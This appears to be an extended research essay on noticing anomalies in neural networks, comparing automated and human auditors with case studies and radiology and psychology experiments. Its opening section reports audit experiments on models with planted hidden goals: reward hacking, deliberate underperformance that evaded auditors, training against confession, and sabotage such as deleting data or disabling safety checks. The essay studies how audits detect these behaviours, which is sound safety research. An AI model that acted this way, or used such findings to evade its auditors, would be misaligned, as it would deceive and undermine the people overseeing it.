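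*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, meaning it exploited flaws in how its training scored answers. In another experiment that year, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could observe only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

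These games are difficult to repeat with people, because anyone who learns the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with software agents. According to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, one agent solved the game 13% of the time under standard settings. The paper itself reports that another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models.

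The agent's 13% success rate is much lower than the human teams' three out of four, but the two are not directly comparable because the 13% comes from repeated runs of a single agent and the human result from only four teams. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model from the original game, so other researchers can run their own comparisons.

### Automated auditors with access to activations

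AuditBench extends the automated approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the right behaviour.

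The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% when given the most effective additional tool. With this tool, another language model wrote many text openings, and the model under investigation continued them outside the chat format. The tool did not require access to activations.

Tools that used activations helped less, and their benefit depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent perform slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into the words they would predict, helped little overall.

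One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The ordinary agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed active latents about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. With the best tools that had no access to activations, it succeeded in 15.

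Some of the failures are relevant to detection without explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave the agents a useful clue, latents about the format of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the specific form of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to find evidence of a behaviour than to identify it conclusively. An agent that finds a relevant clue but doesn't guess correctly counts as a failure, as a person does in the trojan survey.

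AuditBench, too, includes only models with a planted behaviour, so it can't measure false alarms, and the agent always knows there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that faults planted by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop more diffusely. More capable agents might make better use of the same tools.

### An audit with innocent models

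In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could recognise faulty models among normal ones. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling safety checks, and included two versions without this training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 conversations and wrote reports on the models. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

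Bowman classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 32 attempts. The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but its overall reports and average scores did not reflect this, because all five models also misbehaved in more erratic ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour were particularly useful for choosing which to read.

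The human advantage depended partly on the choice of normal models. Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated agent would have succeeded on its own if the normal models had behaved as well as the version of Claude then available to the public.

Bowman also estimated the probability that each model was a saboteur, which he put above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two innocent models. Such estimates measure detection better than grading an explanation as correct or incorrect, because they record how suspicious he was of each model, faulty or normal. With many more models and auditors, researchers could calculate an AUROC from them. But Bowman read conversations, not displays of activations, and he could point to explicit acts of sabotage. In some of the conversations, a model had written that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

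## Case reports: researchers who noticed something odd in a network first

Researchers have also found odd patterns that nobody planted, often while working on something else. Several of these cases are well documented, and people saw some of the patterns before anyone could explain them. In most cases, though, they could describe what they saw immediately, and the network's output had often already gone wrong.

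### Droplets in StyleGAN

Many people noticed blobs that looked like water droplets in pictures made by StyleGAN, an image generator from NVIDIA. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, looked for the cause in the generator's feature maps, each of which is a grid of one unit's activations across the image. They found the droplet in every map at resolutions of 64×64 and above, even when it was hard to see in the finished picture.

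They traced it to a step that rescales each feature map separately to a standard mean and variance. This step can erase information about how strong the maps are relative to one another, and the researchers think a droplet is a way around it. Take an invented map of 64×64 = 4,096 activations with a standard deviation of 1, and change one activation to 640. The variance rises to about:

1 + 640² / 4,096 = 101

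The standard deviation is now about 10, so the rescaling makes the rest of the map ten times fainter. The height of a spike can therefore set the strength of the rest of the map. The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the rescaling step, which supports this explanation. They published the explanation about a year after StyleGAN.

In the invented map, a program that compared the largest value with the standard deviation would find the spike immediately. The automatic measures in use at the time did not detect the droplets. The standard quality score for generated images was 4.40 for faces before the repair and 4.39 after it (lower is better). StyleGAN also learns against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and Karras and colleagues were puzzled that this network hadn't eliminated the droplets. People noticed this fault before the software did,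 but they saw it in the generated images and could easily describe it.

*Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) reports such blobs in nearly all of the generated faces, so an unsupervised detector that learned from StyleGAN's usual activations would probably have wrongly treated the droplet as normal. The droplet was missing from perhaps one image in 1,000. Those images were severely corrupted, and the detector might well have flagged them instead.

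### Outliers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) began by investigating why Meta's network DINOv2 worked poorly with LOST, a program that finds objects in images without labels, when the older DINO had worked well with it. This led them to attention maps, which show how much weight the network gives to each patch. Unlike DINO's maps, DINOv2's had isolated peaks, often in empty background.

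The researchers found that these patches had vectors about ten times as long as the others. They counted patches with vectors longer than 150 as outliers, which made up 2.37% of all patches, and used this cutoff to study when outliers arise. The outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Given a single outlier patch, a simple classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch. But outlier patches contained less information about their own position than ordinary patches did. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They trained new versions with a few extra tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the outliers disappeared. LOST's score with DINOv2 rose from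 35.3 to 55.4 on one collection of images. With another network, OpenCLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) couldn't fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers. Later, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified the neurons that create them and removed the outliers by editing those neurons' activations.

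Vector length would have been a good way to detect the anomaly, but someone has to choose the threshold. Darcet and colleagues picked 150 by hand after seeing that the lengths fell into two groups, and they note that the right value can vary between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead treats the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. That rule adapts to any network, but it marks 2% of the vectors even in a network with nothing wrong.

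### Attention sinks and massive activations

A language model normally stores data about every earlier token in a conversation, but it can save memory by keeping only the data for the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, and the model could no longer predict text well. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but only 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

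To find out why, they plotted the attention of the related Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 short sentences. After the first two layers, most attention went to the first token, whatever it was. They then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and the perplexity was still only 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. They explain this by the fact that attention weights have to add up to 1. When no earlier token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is available to all later ones. They called such tokens attention sinks.

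*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows a related pattern in a three-dimensional plot of about 40,000 activations of Llama-2-7B, with height giving magnitude. Up to four points rise far above the rest. The largest magnitude is about 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. People can see this without training, and a program can find it as easily. The researchers define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

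The plot could not show whether these values mattered, so Sun and colleagues set the four activations to zero. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they fixed the activations at their usual values instead, accuracy was 68.94%, so the activations work like constants that the model needs for every input. Attention also concentrates on the tokens that carry them, which connects them to attention sinks. Sun and colleagues suggest that registers in vision transformers hold similar constants. Darcet and colleagues, who also saw their outliers clearly, thought the registers gathered information about the image.

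Explaining how massive activations arise took even longer. In October 2026, more than two and a half years after Sun and colleagues had described the pattern, Mao, Chen and colleagues still called the mechanism poorly understood in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They traced it to a single number in the vector that enters one particular feed-forward network. When that number is large enough, or small enough in some models, massive activations appear in the output. Before this paper, people could state the cue exactly but did not know its cause.

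### Glitch tokens

The glitch tokens of 2023 come closest to an anomaly that people detected without being able to explain it. A language model's weights include a vector for every token in its vocabulary, called an embedding, which the model starts from when it reads that token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, used a program to cluster the 50,257 tokens of the GPT vocabulary by their embeddings. They then looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, expecting a word that fitted the cluster's theme.

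Rumbelow and Watkins write that "something seemed to be wrong". The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", kept turning up across many runs with no apparent connection to the clusters. They first guessed, wrongly, that the strings had the shortest vectors. They then guessed correctly that many of the strings were among the tokens closest to the average of all embeddings.

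When a web search found nothing substantial, they asked ChatGPT about the strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and used ChatGPT to narrow the failures to 374. They considered about 133 of these truly weird. Some led GPT-3 to output insults to the user or claims that it couldn't hear.

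The project took about two months and produced a partial explanation. The developers had built the vocabulary from one collection of text and trained the models on a more carefully selected one, so some tokens hardly ever appeared in training. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers traced several of the strings to usernames from a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upwards. One reader objected that being close to everything is a well-known effect in high-dimensional spaces.

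No single distance threshold would have found all of these tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, report that the strange tokens lay closest to the average in GPT2-small and GPT-J. In GPT2-xl they tended to be as far from it as possible, and the closest tokens were ordinary words such as "It" and "That". Even in GPT2-small, 4 of the 20 most distant tokens are on the list of strange ones. Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, have since developed an automatic method for finding such tokens that combines vocabulary analysis, measurements of the weights, and test prompts.

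Asking the model to repeat each token is a much simpler test, and it would have found many glitch tokens without looking inside the model. Willison (2025) describes an exploration that used this test on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. The token " Nameeee", for example, came back as an emoji or a mathematical expression. The test is easy to run, but before 2023 few people had a reason to try it on every token, and the researchers in this case had one because of their unease.

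### Watching a training run

Engineers who train large models also watch for signs of trouble, usually in curves on a screen. The best-documented example is Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. According to *OPT* (2022), the team had to change the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, several times during the run. *OPT* also links the points where training broke down to spikes in the size of the final layer's activations. Since that size was already a number on a graph, a program could have compared it with a threshold.

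The case is more valuable for its records because, unlike a research paper, a log kept during training includes suspicions from before anyone knew whether they were justified. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the team's notes, including the full logbook. Lockwood's *OPT-175B* describes 114 pages that on-call engineers wrote between November 2021 and January 2022, and calculates that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

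Experienced people can also decide that an odd pattern is harmless. In 2025, the team training Marin 32B, another language model, saw sudden spikes in the loss, the measure of its prediction errors. Many of the people they consulted said the spikes were fine if the model recovered quickly, which it did. The model was also well ahead of the team's other test models. The team still tried several remedies, such as a tighter limit on the size of the weight updates. Reports rarely include such reassurances, though measuring how well people detect anomalies depends as much on what they judge normal as on what they flag.

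Once engineers suspect a cause, they can test it and set an alarm, but the alarm may not work for other causes. Earlier work had found that training with too high a learning rate breaks down once the largest attention logit, one of the raw scores that determine where attention goes, passes about 4,000. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports a threshold of only about 1,800 with noisy data, so an alarm set at 4,000 would have come too late. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* cites research in which unusually small embeddings and activations destabilised training, so an alarm for large values isn't enough either.

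### Sharks, baseballs and steam locomotives

Activation atlases are meant to give an overview of a network, whereas people in the cases above mostly looked at a display because something had failed or they had a particular question. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a program that takes one activation vector from each of a million photographs and places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The program then divides the map into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell and generates an image to represent that average.

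The researchers also made maps that compare two classes. On the map comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they saw something round, shiny and metallic on the "scuba diver" side, which also strongly supported the answer "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. On another map, a single detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

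They tested the second association by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's answer changed to "great white shark", or to "baseball" when the pasted baseball was larger. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also reports a broader test, in which the researchers tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared the patches with squares of random noise to check whether a patch worked only by covering part of the original object.

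This is good evidence that an overview can draw attention to a flaw nobody was looking for. The researchers say the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them, although they expect another approach to be better for a systematic search. They also acknowledge that not every comparison reveals such a patch and that they tested only one network. But the viewers could name the baseball and the metal tank, so they were not detecting anomalies they couldn't explain.

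Atlases would be less useful for noticing changes between versions of a model. The researchers found it hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different models, because the layouts aren't comparable. A viewer who remembered an earlier atlas could easily mistake a change in layout for an anomaly.

### Missing false alarms

The table shows what first drew attention to each oddity and which simple statistic could have picked it out.

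| Oddity | First sign | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN droplets | Blobs in finished images | Largest value in a feature map, compared with its standard deviation |
| Vision-transformer outliers | Poor object discovery | Length of each patch's vector |
| Attention sinks | Failure to predict text | Share of attention on the first token |
| Massive activations | Extreme values in the activations | Largest activation divided by the median |
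| Glitch tokens | Strange strings near cluster centres | Distance from the average embedding, in both directions |

Only the last two cases began with the network's internals. All five statistics are easy to compute, but they look more obvious in the table than they were, since researchers chose most of them after seeing the pattern. The Mahalanobis distance could have missed several of these oddities because they occur on almost every input and so would count as normal. People noticed them because they had expectations from elsewhere, such as that attention would follow meaning or that DINOv2 would behave like DINO.

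These cases can't show how often such impressions are right, because researchers publish their successes and seldom mention the oddities that turned out to be harmless. Suppose the members of a lab look at 10,000 displays in a year, and 20 contain a real fault. If they flagged one display in ten at random, they would flag about 1,000 and catch about two of the faults. If only those two led to papers, readers would see two impressive discoveries and none of the roughly 998 false alarms.

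Published accounts also tend to be tidier than the work behind them. The papers on vision transformers and attention sinks present the oddity and an explanation together, so readers can't tell how long the researchers suspected something before they could explain it, or what else they suspected first. Rumbelow and Watkins are unusual in reporting a guess that failed. Most of the observers were also specialists, and several already knew that something was wrong, so their success is weak evidence about whether ordinary people could learn to monitor a network that appears to work.

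A log of all suspicions would fill much of this gap. Each entry would need a date, a copy of the display and whatever the viewer could say about it, written before anyone investigated. It should also record the values of simple statistics at that moment, to show whether an automatic alarm would have gone off first. The log should include the outcome even if nobody finds a cause, or if the pattern turns out to occur in networks that have learned nothing.

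Such a log would show how many suspicions were justified and how long they took to explain. To estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, viewers would also have to record the displays that looked normal to them, and investigators would have to examine a random sample of those as thoroughly as the suspicious ones. Meta's logbook could be a model if engineers also noted the graphs that didn't worry them.

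## Experiments on people who detect what they cannot describe

Nobody counted false alarms for the case reports, but experimenters in medicine and psychology routinely count them. They mix normal and abnormal material, measure how well people tell the two apart, and then ask what those people know about their own judgements. The most relevant results come from breast screening.

### Half a second with a mammogram

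Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested 49 radiologists who specialised in breast imaging. The researchers drew their images from 120 pairs of mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them from women with cancer. They chose subtle masses and tissue distortions and left out more obvious cancers, because noticing a bright white spot in under a second would be unsurprising.

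In the basic version, each trial went like this:

1. A cross appeared in the centre of the screen for half a second.
2. The mammogram appeared for half a second, long enough to look at perhaps two places.
3. A white outline of the breasts replaced it.
4. The radiologist clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality, even if the case had seemed normal.
5. The radiologist rated the case from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 100 (clearly normal).

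When the screen showed both breasts of the same woman, the radiologists distinguished cancer from normal cases with a d′ of 1.14 (an AUROC of about 0.79). But only 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormality, which was not significantly different from the 18% expected from random clicks.

Lucky glimpses of the lesion can't easily explain this combination. Suppose the radiologists saw the lesion in a share p of the cancer cases and guessed in all the others. With a d′ of 1.14 and no bias towards either answer, they would flag 72% of the cancers and 28% of the normal cases:

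p + (1 − p) × 0.28 = 0.72

This gives p = 0.61. If they had clicked on every lesion they saw, about two-thirds of their clicks would have been correct.

Evans and colleagues then varied the images to find out what the radiologists were responding to. Each d′ in the table measures how well the radiologists distinguished the images from equivalent images of women without cancer.

| What appeared for half a second | Radiologists | d′ |
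|---|---|---|
| Both breasts of one woman, one with cancer | 14 | 1.14 |
| A breast with cancer and a breast from a healthy woman | 14 | 0.66 |
| A breast with cancer and the healthy breast of another patient | 14 | 0.40 |
| A single breast with cancer | 15 | 1.16 |
| A single healthy breast, with cancer in the other one | 15 | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 9 | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse pattern only | 9 | 0.26 |
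| A small patch that includes the lesion | 11 | 1.47 |
| A small patch from elsewhere in the same breast | 11 | 0.33 |
| A small patch from the opposite, healthy breast | 11 | 0.40 |

A woman's two breasts usually look roughly alike, so the radiologists might have been detecting a difference between them. Pairing images of breasts from different women made the task harder, but the radiologists still did better than chance, and they did as well with a single breast as with a matching pair. They don't need symmetry, although they may use it.

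The fine-detail images contained only the rapid changes between light and dark, and the coarse images only the gradual ones. Nearly all the useful signal was in the fine detail, which is unusual because people who glimpse an ordinary scene tend to take in its coarse layout first. The radiologists also failed to locate the lesion, and together these results suggest that they were responding to the texture of the tissue.

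The most striking results come from images with no lesion in them at all. A patch covered about an eighth of a breast, and the lesion-free patches gave a d′ of only 0.33 to 0.40. Eight independent patches would together give:

d′ = √8 × 0.33 = 0.93

d′ = √8 × 0.40 = 1.13

Evans and colleagues point out that this is enough to account for the results with whole breasts. But radiologists who saw a whole healthy breast from a cancer patient reached 0.59, about half the value predicted from its patches. The patches may largely repeat the same information, or half a second may be too short to use all of it.

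Dense breast tissue is a known risk factor for cancer, so the radiologists might have been responding to density. Two other radiologists rated the density of every image, and someone who judged by density alone would have had a d′ of 0.47 and 0.34 in the two conditions with mismatched breasts. The participants' actual values, 0.66 and 0.40, were not significantly higher. But the participants' ratings hardly correlated with density (0.02 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second), so they were probably using something else. Evans and colleagues concede that a larger experiment might find a connection.

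### Images from before the cancer was visible

If the signal is spread through the tissue, it might be there before any tumour is visible. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs of cancer appear*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 experienced readers 200 images of single breasts for half a second each. Forty images were normal, and 40 came from each of four other categories.

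| Compared with normal images | Median AUROC | Approximate d′ | Readers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 1.3 | 23 of 23 |
| Taken two years before diagnosis, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.65 | 0.5 | 21 of 23 |
| Healthy breast opposite a cancer | 0.64 | 0.5 | 22 of 23 |
| Taken two years before diagnosis, with no visible sign | 0.56 | 0.2 | 20 of 23 |

The famous result is in the last row. If all 23 radiologists had been guessing independently, the chance of 20 or more scoring above 0.5 would have been one in 4,096. But only two of them individually scored high enough to give convincing evidence of the ability. That takes an AUROC of roughly 0.63, because with 40 images of each kind, a guessing reader's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.065.

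The readers' scores were also not fully independent, since they all saw the same images. If the 40 images from future patients happened to look slightly odd for some unrelated reason, every reader's score would have risen. Brennan and colleagues checked for some such coincidences. The result remained significant without the two highest-rated images, and tissue density didn't differ significantly between the groups. A better safeguard is to repeat the experiment with other images. Evans, Kulpan and Wolfe (2019) did so with mammograms taken three years before the cancer showed localised signs, and radiologists again performed above chance.

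In a later replication, *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse or a first impression* (2021), Raat, Farr and colleagues discovered afterwards that their images from future cancer patients were less dense than their normal images. Anyone judging by density would therefore have rated the future patients as more normal than the healthy women, as 23 untrained observers did. The radiologists rated the future patients as more abnormal. The signal was weaker than in the earlier studies, but density is very unlikely to have produced it.

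Raat and colleagues also tested whether the half-second limit matters. They told 11 radiologists to look for as long as they liked but to report a first impression, and compared them with 16 others who saw the images for half a second. The group without a time limit took about five and a half seconds per image and had a somewhat higher d′, but its AUROC was not significantly higher. The untrained observers stayed at chance even with unlimited time.

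Radiologists still do better with a full examination than with a glimpse. Raat and colleagues cite a d′ of 1.9 for radiologists who could look freely at one set of mammograms, compared with about 1 after a quarter of a second.

### Whether radiologists know more than they show

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that radiologists really detect cancers they cannot locate. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the radiologists had no idea where to look. A click just outside the lesion also counts as a complete miss, even though the radiologist knew roughly where it was. And in any detection task, some correct answers are guesses, which involve no knowledge of the location.

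Twelve experienced readers were tested on 160 images of single breasts, half of which contained a mass. After a quarter of a second, the readers could detect and locate the masses better than chance. Many of their clicks that seemed wrong still contained coarse information about the mass's location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, a follow-up with chest X-rays, found that a nodule shown for 200 milliseconds drew radiologists' attention to its position even when the nodule was irrelevant to their task.

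The two groups used different kinds of image. The masses in Carrigan and colleagues' images averaged 27 millimetres across, compared with 18 in the earlier experiments, and half were easy to see. Carrigan's team also told participants to look for a mass, which encourages people to search for an object. Radiologists can probably locate an abnormality when it is fairly conspicuous. This doesn't explain how they could classify a healthy breast, where there is nothing to locate.

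A larger gap in the evidence for tacit detection is that Evans and colleagues asked radiologists for a rating and a location, but didn't ask them to name the cue. A radiologist who can't say where the abnormality is may still be able to say what the tissue looked like. The cue may be hard to name, because the researchers still don't know exactly which visual features produce the impression. But a radiologist might have said that the texture looked coarse, which would be a good enough description.

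A computer can apparently capture at least part of the cue. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that measurements of the whole image predict radiologists' first impressions of it. This is what we would expect from the computability argument.

### Repeating the test and training novices

An unexplained impression would be more useful if the same image produced it every time. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) showed 39 readers the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. They compared each reader's two sets of ratings using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the sets are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. They treated 0.6 as the minimum for research and 0.75 as good. Only 13 readers reached 0.6, and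 none reached 0.75.

Different readers agreed with one another even less (correlation 0.31). The most accurate third were more consistent than the rest, but still not reliable by this standard. Gandomkar and colleagues add that a case that feels normal may well be abnormal, so radiologists should keep searching. They also cite their earlier finding that the readers with the best first impressions were not necessarily the best in ordinary practice.

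Studies of novices are the most useful for anyone who wants to train people on displays of activations. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 people with no medical background nine training sessions. After each image, the participants learned only whether it was normal or abnormal. Nobody told them what to look for or where. The programme took roughly ten hours, including tests before the training, just after it and a week later, in which each image appeared for half a second.

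Twelve of the 15 participants had a higher d′ after training for every category of image. Nine of those twelve had also improved steadily over the sessions, and they learned to detect abnormality even in images with no visible lesion. But much of the improvement was gone a week later. The result for these nine also can't be taken to represent everyone, because the researchers selected them for their progress.

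The same study compared the participants with a neural network built for breast screening. The network did well on images with visible lesions and poorly on those without. The participants may have noticed something the network missed because they had also received feedback on lesion-free images, whereas the network's designers had trained it to recognise lesions. A fair comparison would train a network on the same images with the same labels.

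*Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023) reports that, after brief training, 20 novices could detect abnormalities in tissue samples they saw for half a second. Some parts of their skill were related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like. The paper suggests teaching radiologists and pathologists the normal pattern directly. The findings are encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn a network's normal activity first and then report whatever doesn't fit, although the participants had practised on the kind of material used in the test.

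### Artificial grammar learning

Psychologists have argued for much longer about a laboratory task in which the experimenter knows every rule. Arthur Reber introduced it in *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967). An artificial grammar is a small set of rules for producing strings of letters. The following one is invented, but works like Reber's:

| Position | Letters you may write | Next position |
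|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | T | 2 |
| 1 (start) | V | 3 |
| 2 | P | stay at 2 |
| 2 | S | stop |
| 3 | T | stay at 3 |
| 3 | X | 2 |

The string VTXPS starts at position 1, where V leads to position 3. T stays at position 3, X leads to position 2, P stays there, and S ends the string. TPPS, VXS and VTTXPS also follow the rules. TPXS breaks them because X can't follow P.

Reber asked participants to memorise strings without telling them that the strings followed rules. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to judge which new strings followed them. They were right 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, though they could say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the structure of the rules without being aware of it. In later experiments of this kind, people typically score between 60% and 70%.

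Critics replied that people can do well knowing much less. Someone might have noticed only which pairs of letters occur together. In the invented grammar, no valid string contains PX, so anyone who knows this can reject TPXS. Knowing the pairs doesn't help with TTXS, which breaks the rules even though each of its pairs (TT, TX and XS) appears in some valid string.

Suppose half of the invalid strings in a test contain an impossible pair. A participant who rejects only those strings will be right about all the valid strings and half of the invalid ones, for a score of 75%. If the participant knows only half of the impossible pairs, the score falls to about 63%. Both scores are in the range of actual results, and a participant could reach either without any knowledge of the grammar as a whole.

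People can often report this kind of partial knowledge when the question is specific enough. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had participants mark the letters that made each string right or wrong. The simple rules implied by these marks accounted for how accurately people had sorted the strings. A participant who says "I don't know the rules" may be answering honestly about the grammar and still know that the letters PX look wrong.

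Shanks and St John (1994), in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems*, turned this into a general objection. A test of awareness has to cover the information people used, which may not be the information the experimenter had in mind. It also has to be as sensitive as the test of performance. If people can sort strings using a faint impression but describe a rule only when they are confident of it, they will seem to know more than they can tell even if all their knowledge is conscious. Few experiments met both conditions, and Shanks and St John found little convincing evidence of unconscious learning in those that did.

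Newell and Shanks (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They also called for reliable measures of awareness, taken immediately, before people forget or make up a reason.

An unreliable awareness test can misclassify people who are partly aware. Suppose an experimenter asks eight yes-or-no questions and treats anyone with four or fewer correct answers as unaware. A person who knows enough to answer 70% of such questions correctly will still get four or fewer right 19% of the time. If the experimenter then analyses only the "unaware" participants, some partly aware people will be included, and their good performance will look like unconscious knowledge. *Regressive Research* (Shanks, 2017) describes this problem.

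### Replies to the objection

Reber and his colleagues answered that marking letters doesn't prove people had a rule in mind. People who have to mark something may mark the part that feels wrong without knowing why.

Other defenders, such as Dienes and Scott (2005), instead asked people after each judgement whether it came from a random guess, intuition, a rule or a memory. People were right more often than chance when they said they had guessed or followed their intuition. Dienes and Scott distinguish knowing that a string is wrong from knowing what makes it wrong, and a person can have the first without the second. Flagging an anomaly requires only the first. The sceptics can reply that people may just use "intuition" to mean knowledge they are not very sure of.

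Evidence from patients with amnesia is harder to attribute to modesty. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992) found that such patients sorted new strings about as well as healthy people but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This suggests that there are two kinds of learning and that amnesia damages only one. But Kinder and Shanks (2001) reproduced the pattern in a computer model with a single memory system by slowing its learning, which harmed recognition more than sorting.

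The dispute remains open, partly because the two sides mean different things by "awareness". For someone monitoring a neural network, it matters little whether a viewer's knowledge is strictly unconscious or merely vague, as long as the viewer flags anomalies correctly. If the sceptics are right, better questions should get viewers to describe the cue they are using, which would help with monitoring.

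### The chick sexers

People often cite chick sexing as a skill that nobody can explain. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, when they look almost alike. Experts sort about a thousand chicks an hour with about 98% accuracy. According to folklore, they can't say how they do it, and a beginner can learn only by guessing next to a master who says whether each guess is right.

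Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested this in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). They interviewed an expert who had sexed about 55 million chicks and found that the difficult cases depended largely on the shape of one small structure, which tends to be rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They explained this difference in a single page of instructions. People with no experience then judged the sex of 18 chicks from photographs.

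| Who judged the photographs | Accuracy | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | about 60% | 0.5 |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 2.0 |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 1.2 |

After the instructions, the novices also tended to find the same photographs easy or hard as the experts did, which they hadn't before.

The experiment shows that a cue reputed to be indescribable could be written on one page and explained in minutes, once somebody had interviewed the right person. Researchers had similarly got experienced nurses to describe the signs of infection. The experiment doesn't show that every sexer could have named the cue, or that the novices had become professionals. Real sexers handle live chicks, have to expose the structure first, and work at great speed, and the photographs included an unusual number of rare and difficult cases.

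### Unconscious lie detection

Some claims of hidden knowledge rest on a statistical mistake. Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, showed people videos of suspects who denied stealing money, some of whom were lying. When asked directly, the viewers could not tell who was lying. They then sorted words about lying or honesty while pictures of the suspects appeared, and they reacted slightly faster when a liar's picture was paired with words about lying. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the unconscious mind detects lies better than the conscious one.

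Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg objected in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2015) that a significant difference between two averages doesn't imply accurate classification. The original researchers had scored direct judgements by how many were correct, but reaction times by whether their averages differed. When Franz and von Luxburg used the reaction times to classify each suspect, accuracy was also close to chance.

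A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose 100 people each give 100 responses to liars and 100 to honest suspects. The responses take 690 milliseconds on average for liars and 700 for the others, and individual responses vary with a standard deviation of 150. If all the responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

150 × √(2 / 10,000) = 2.1 milliseconds

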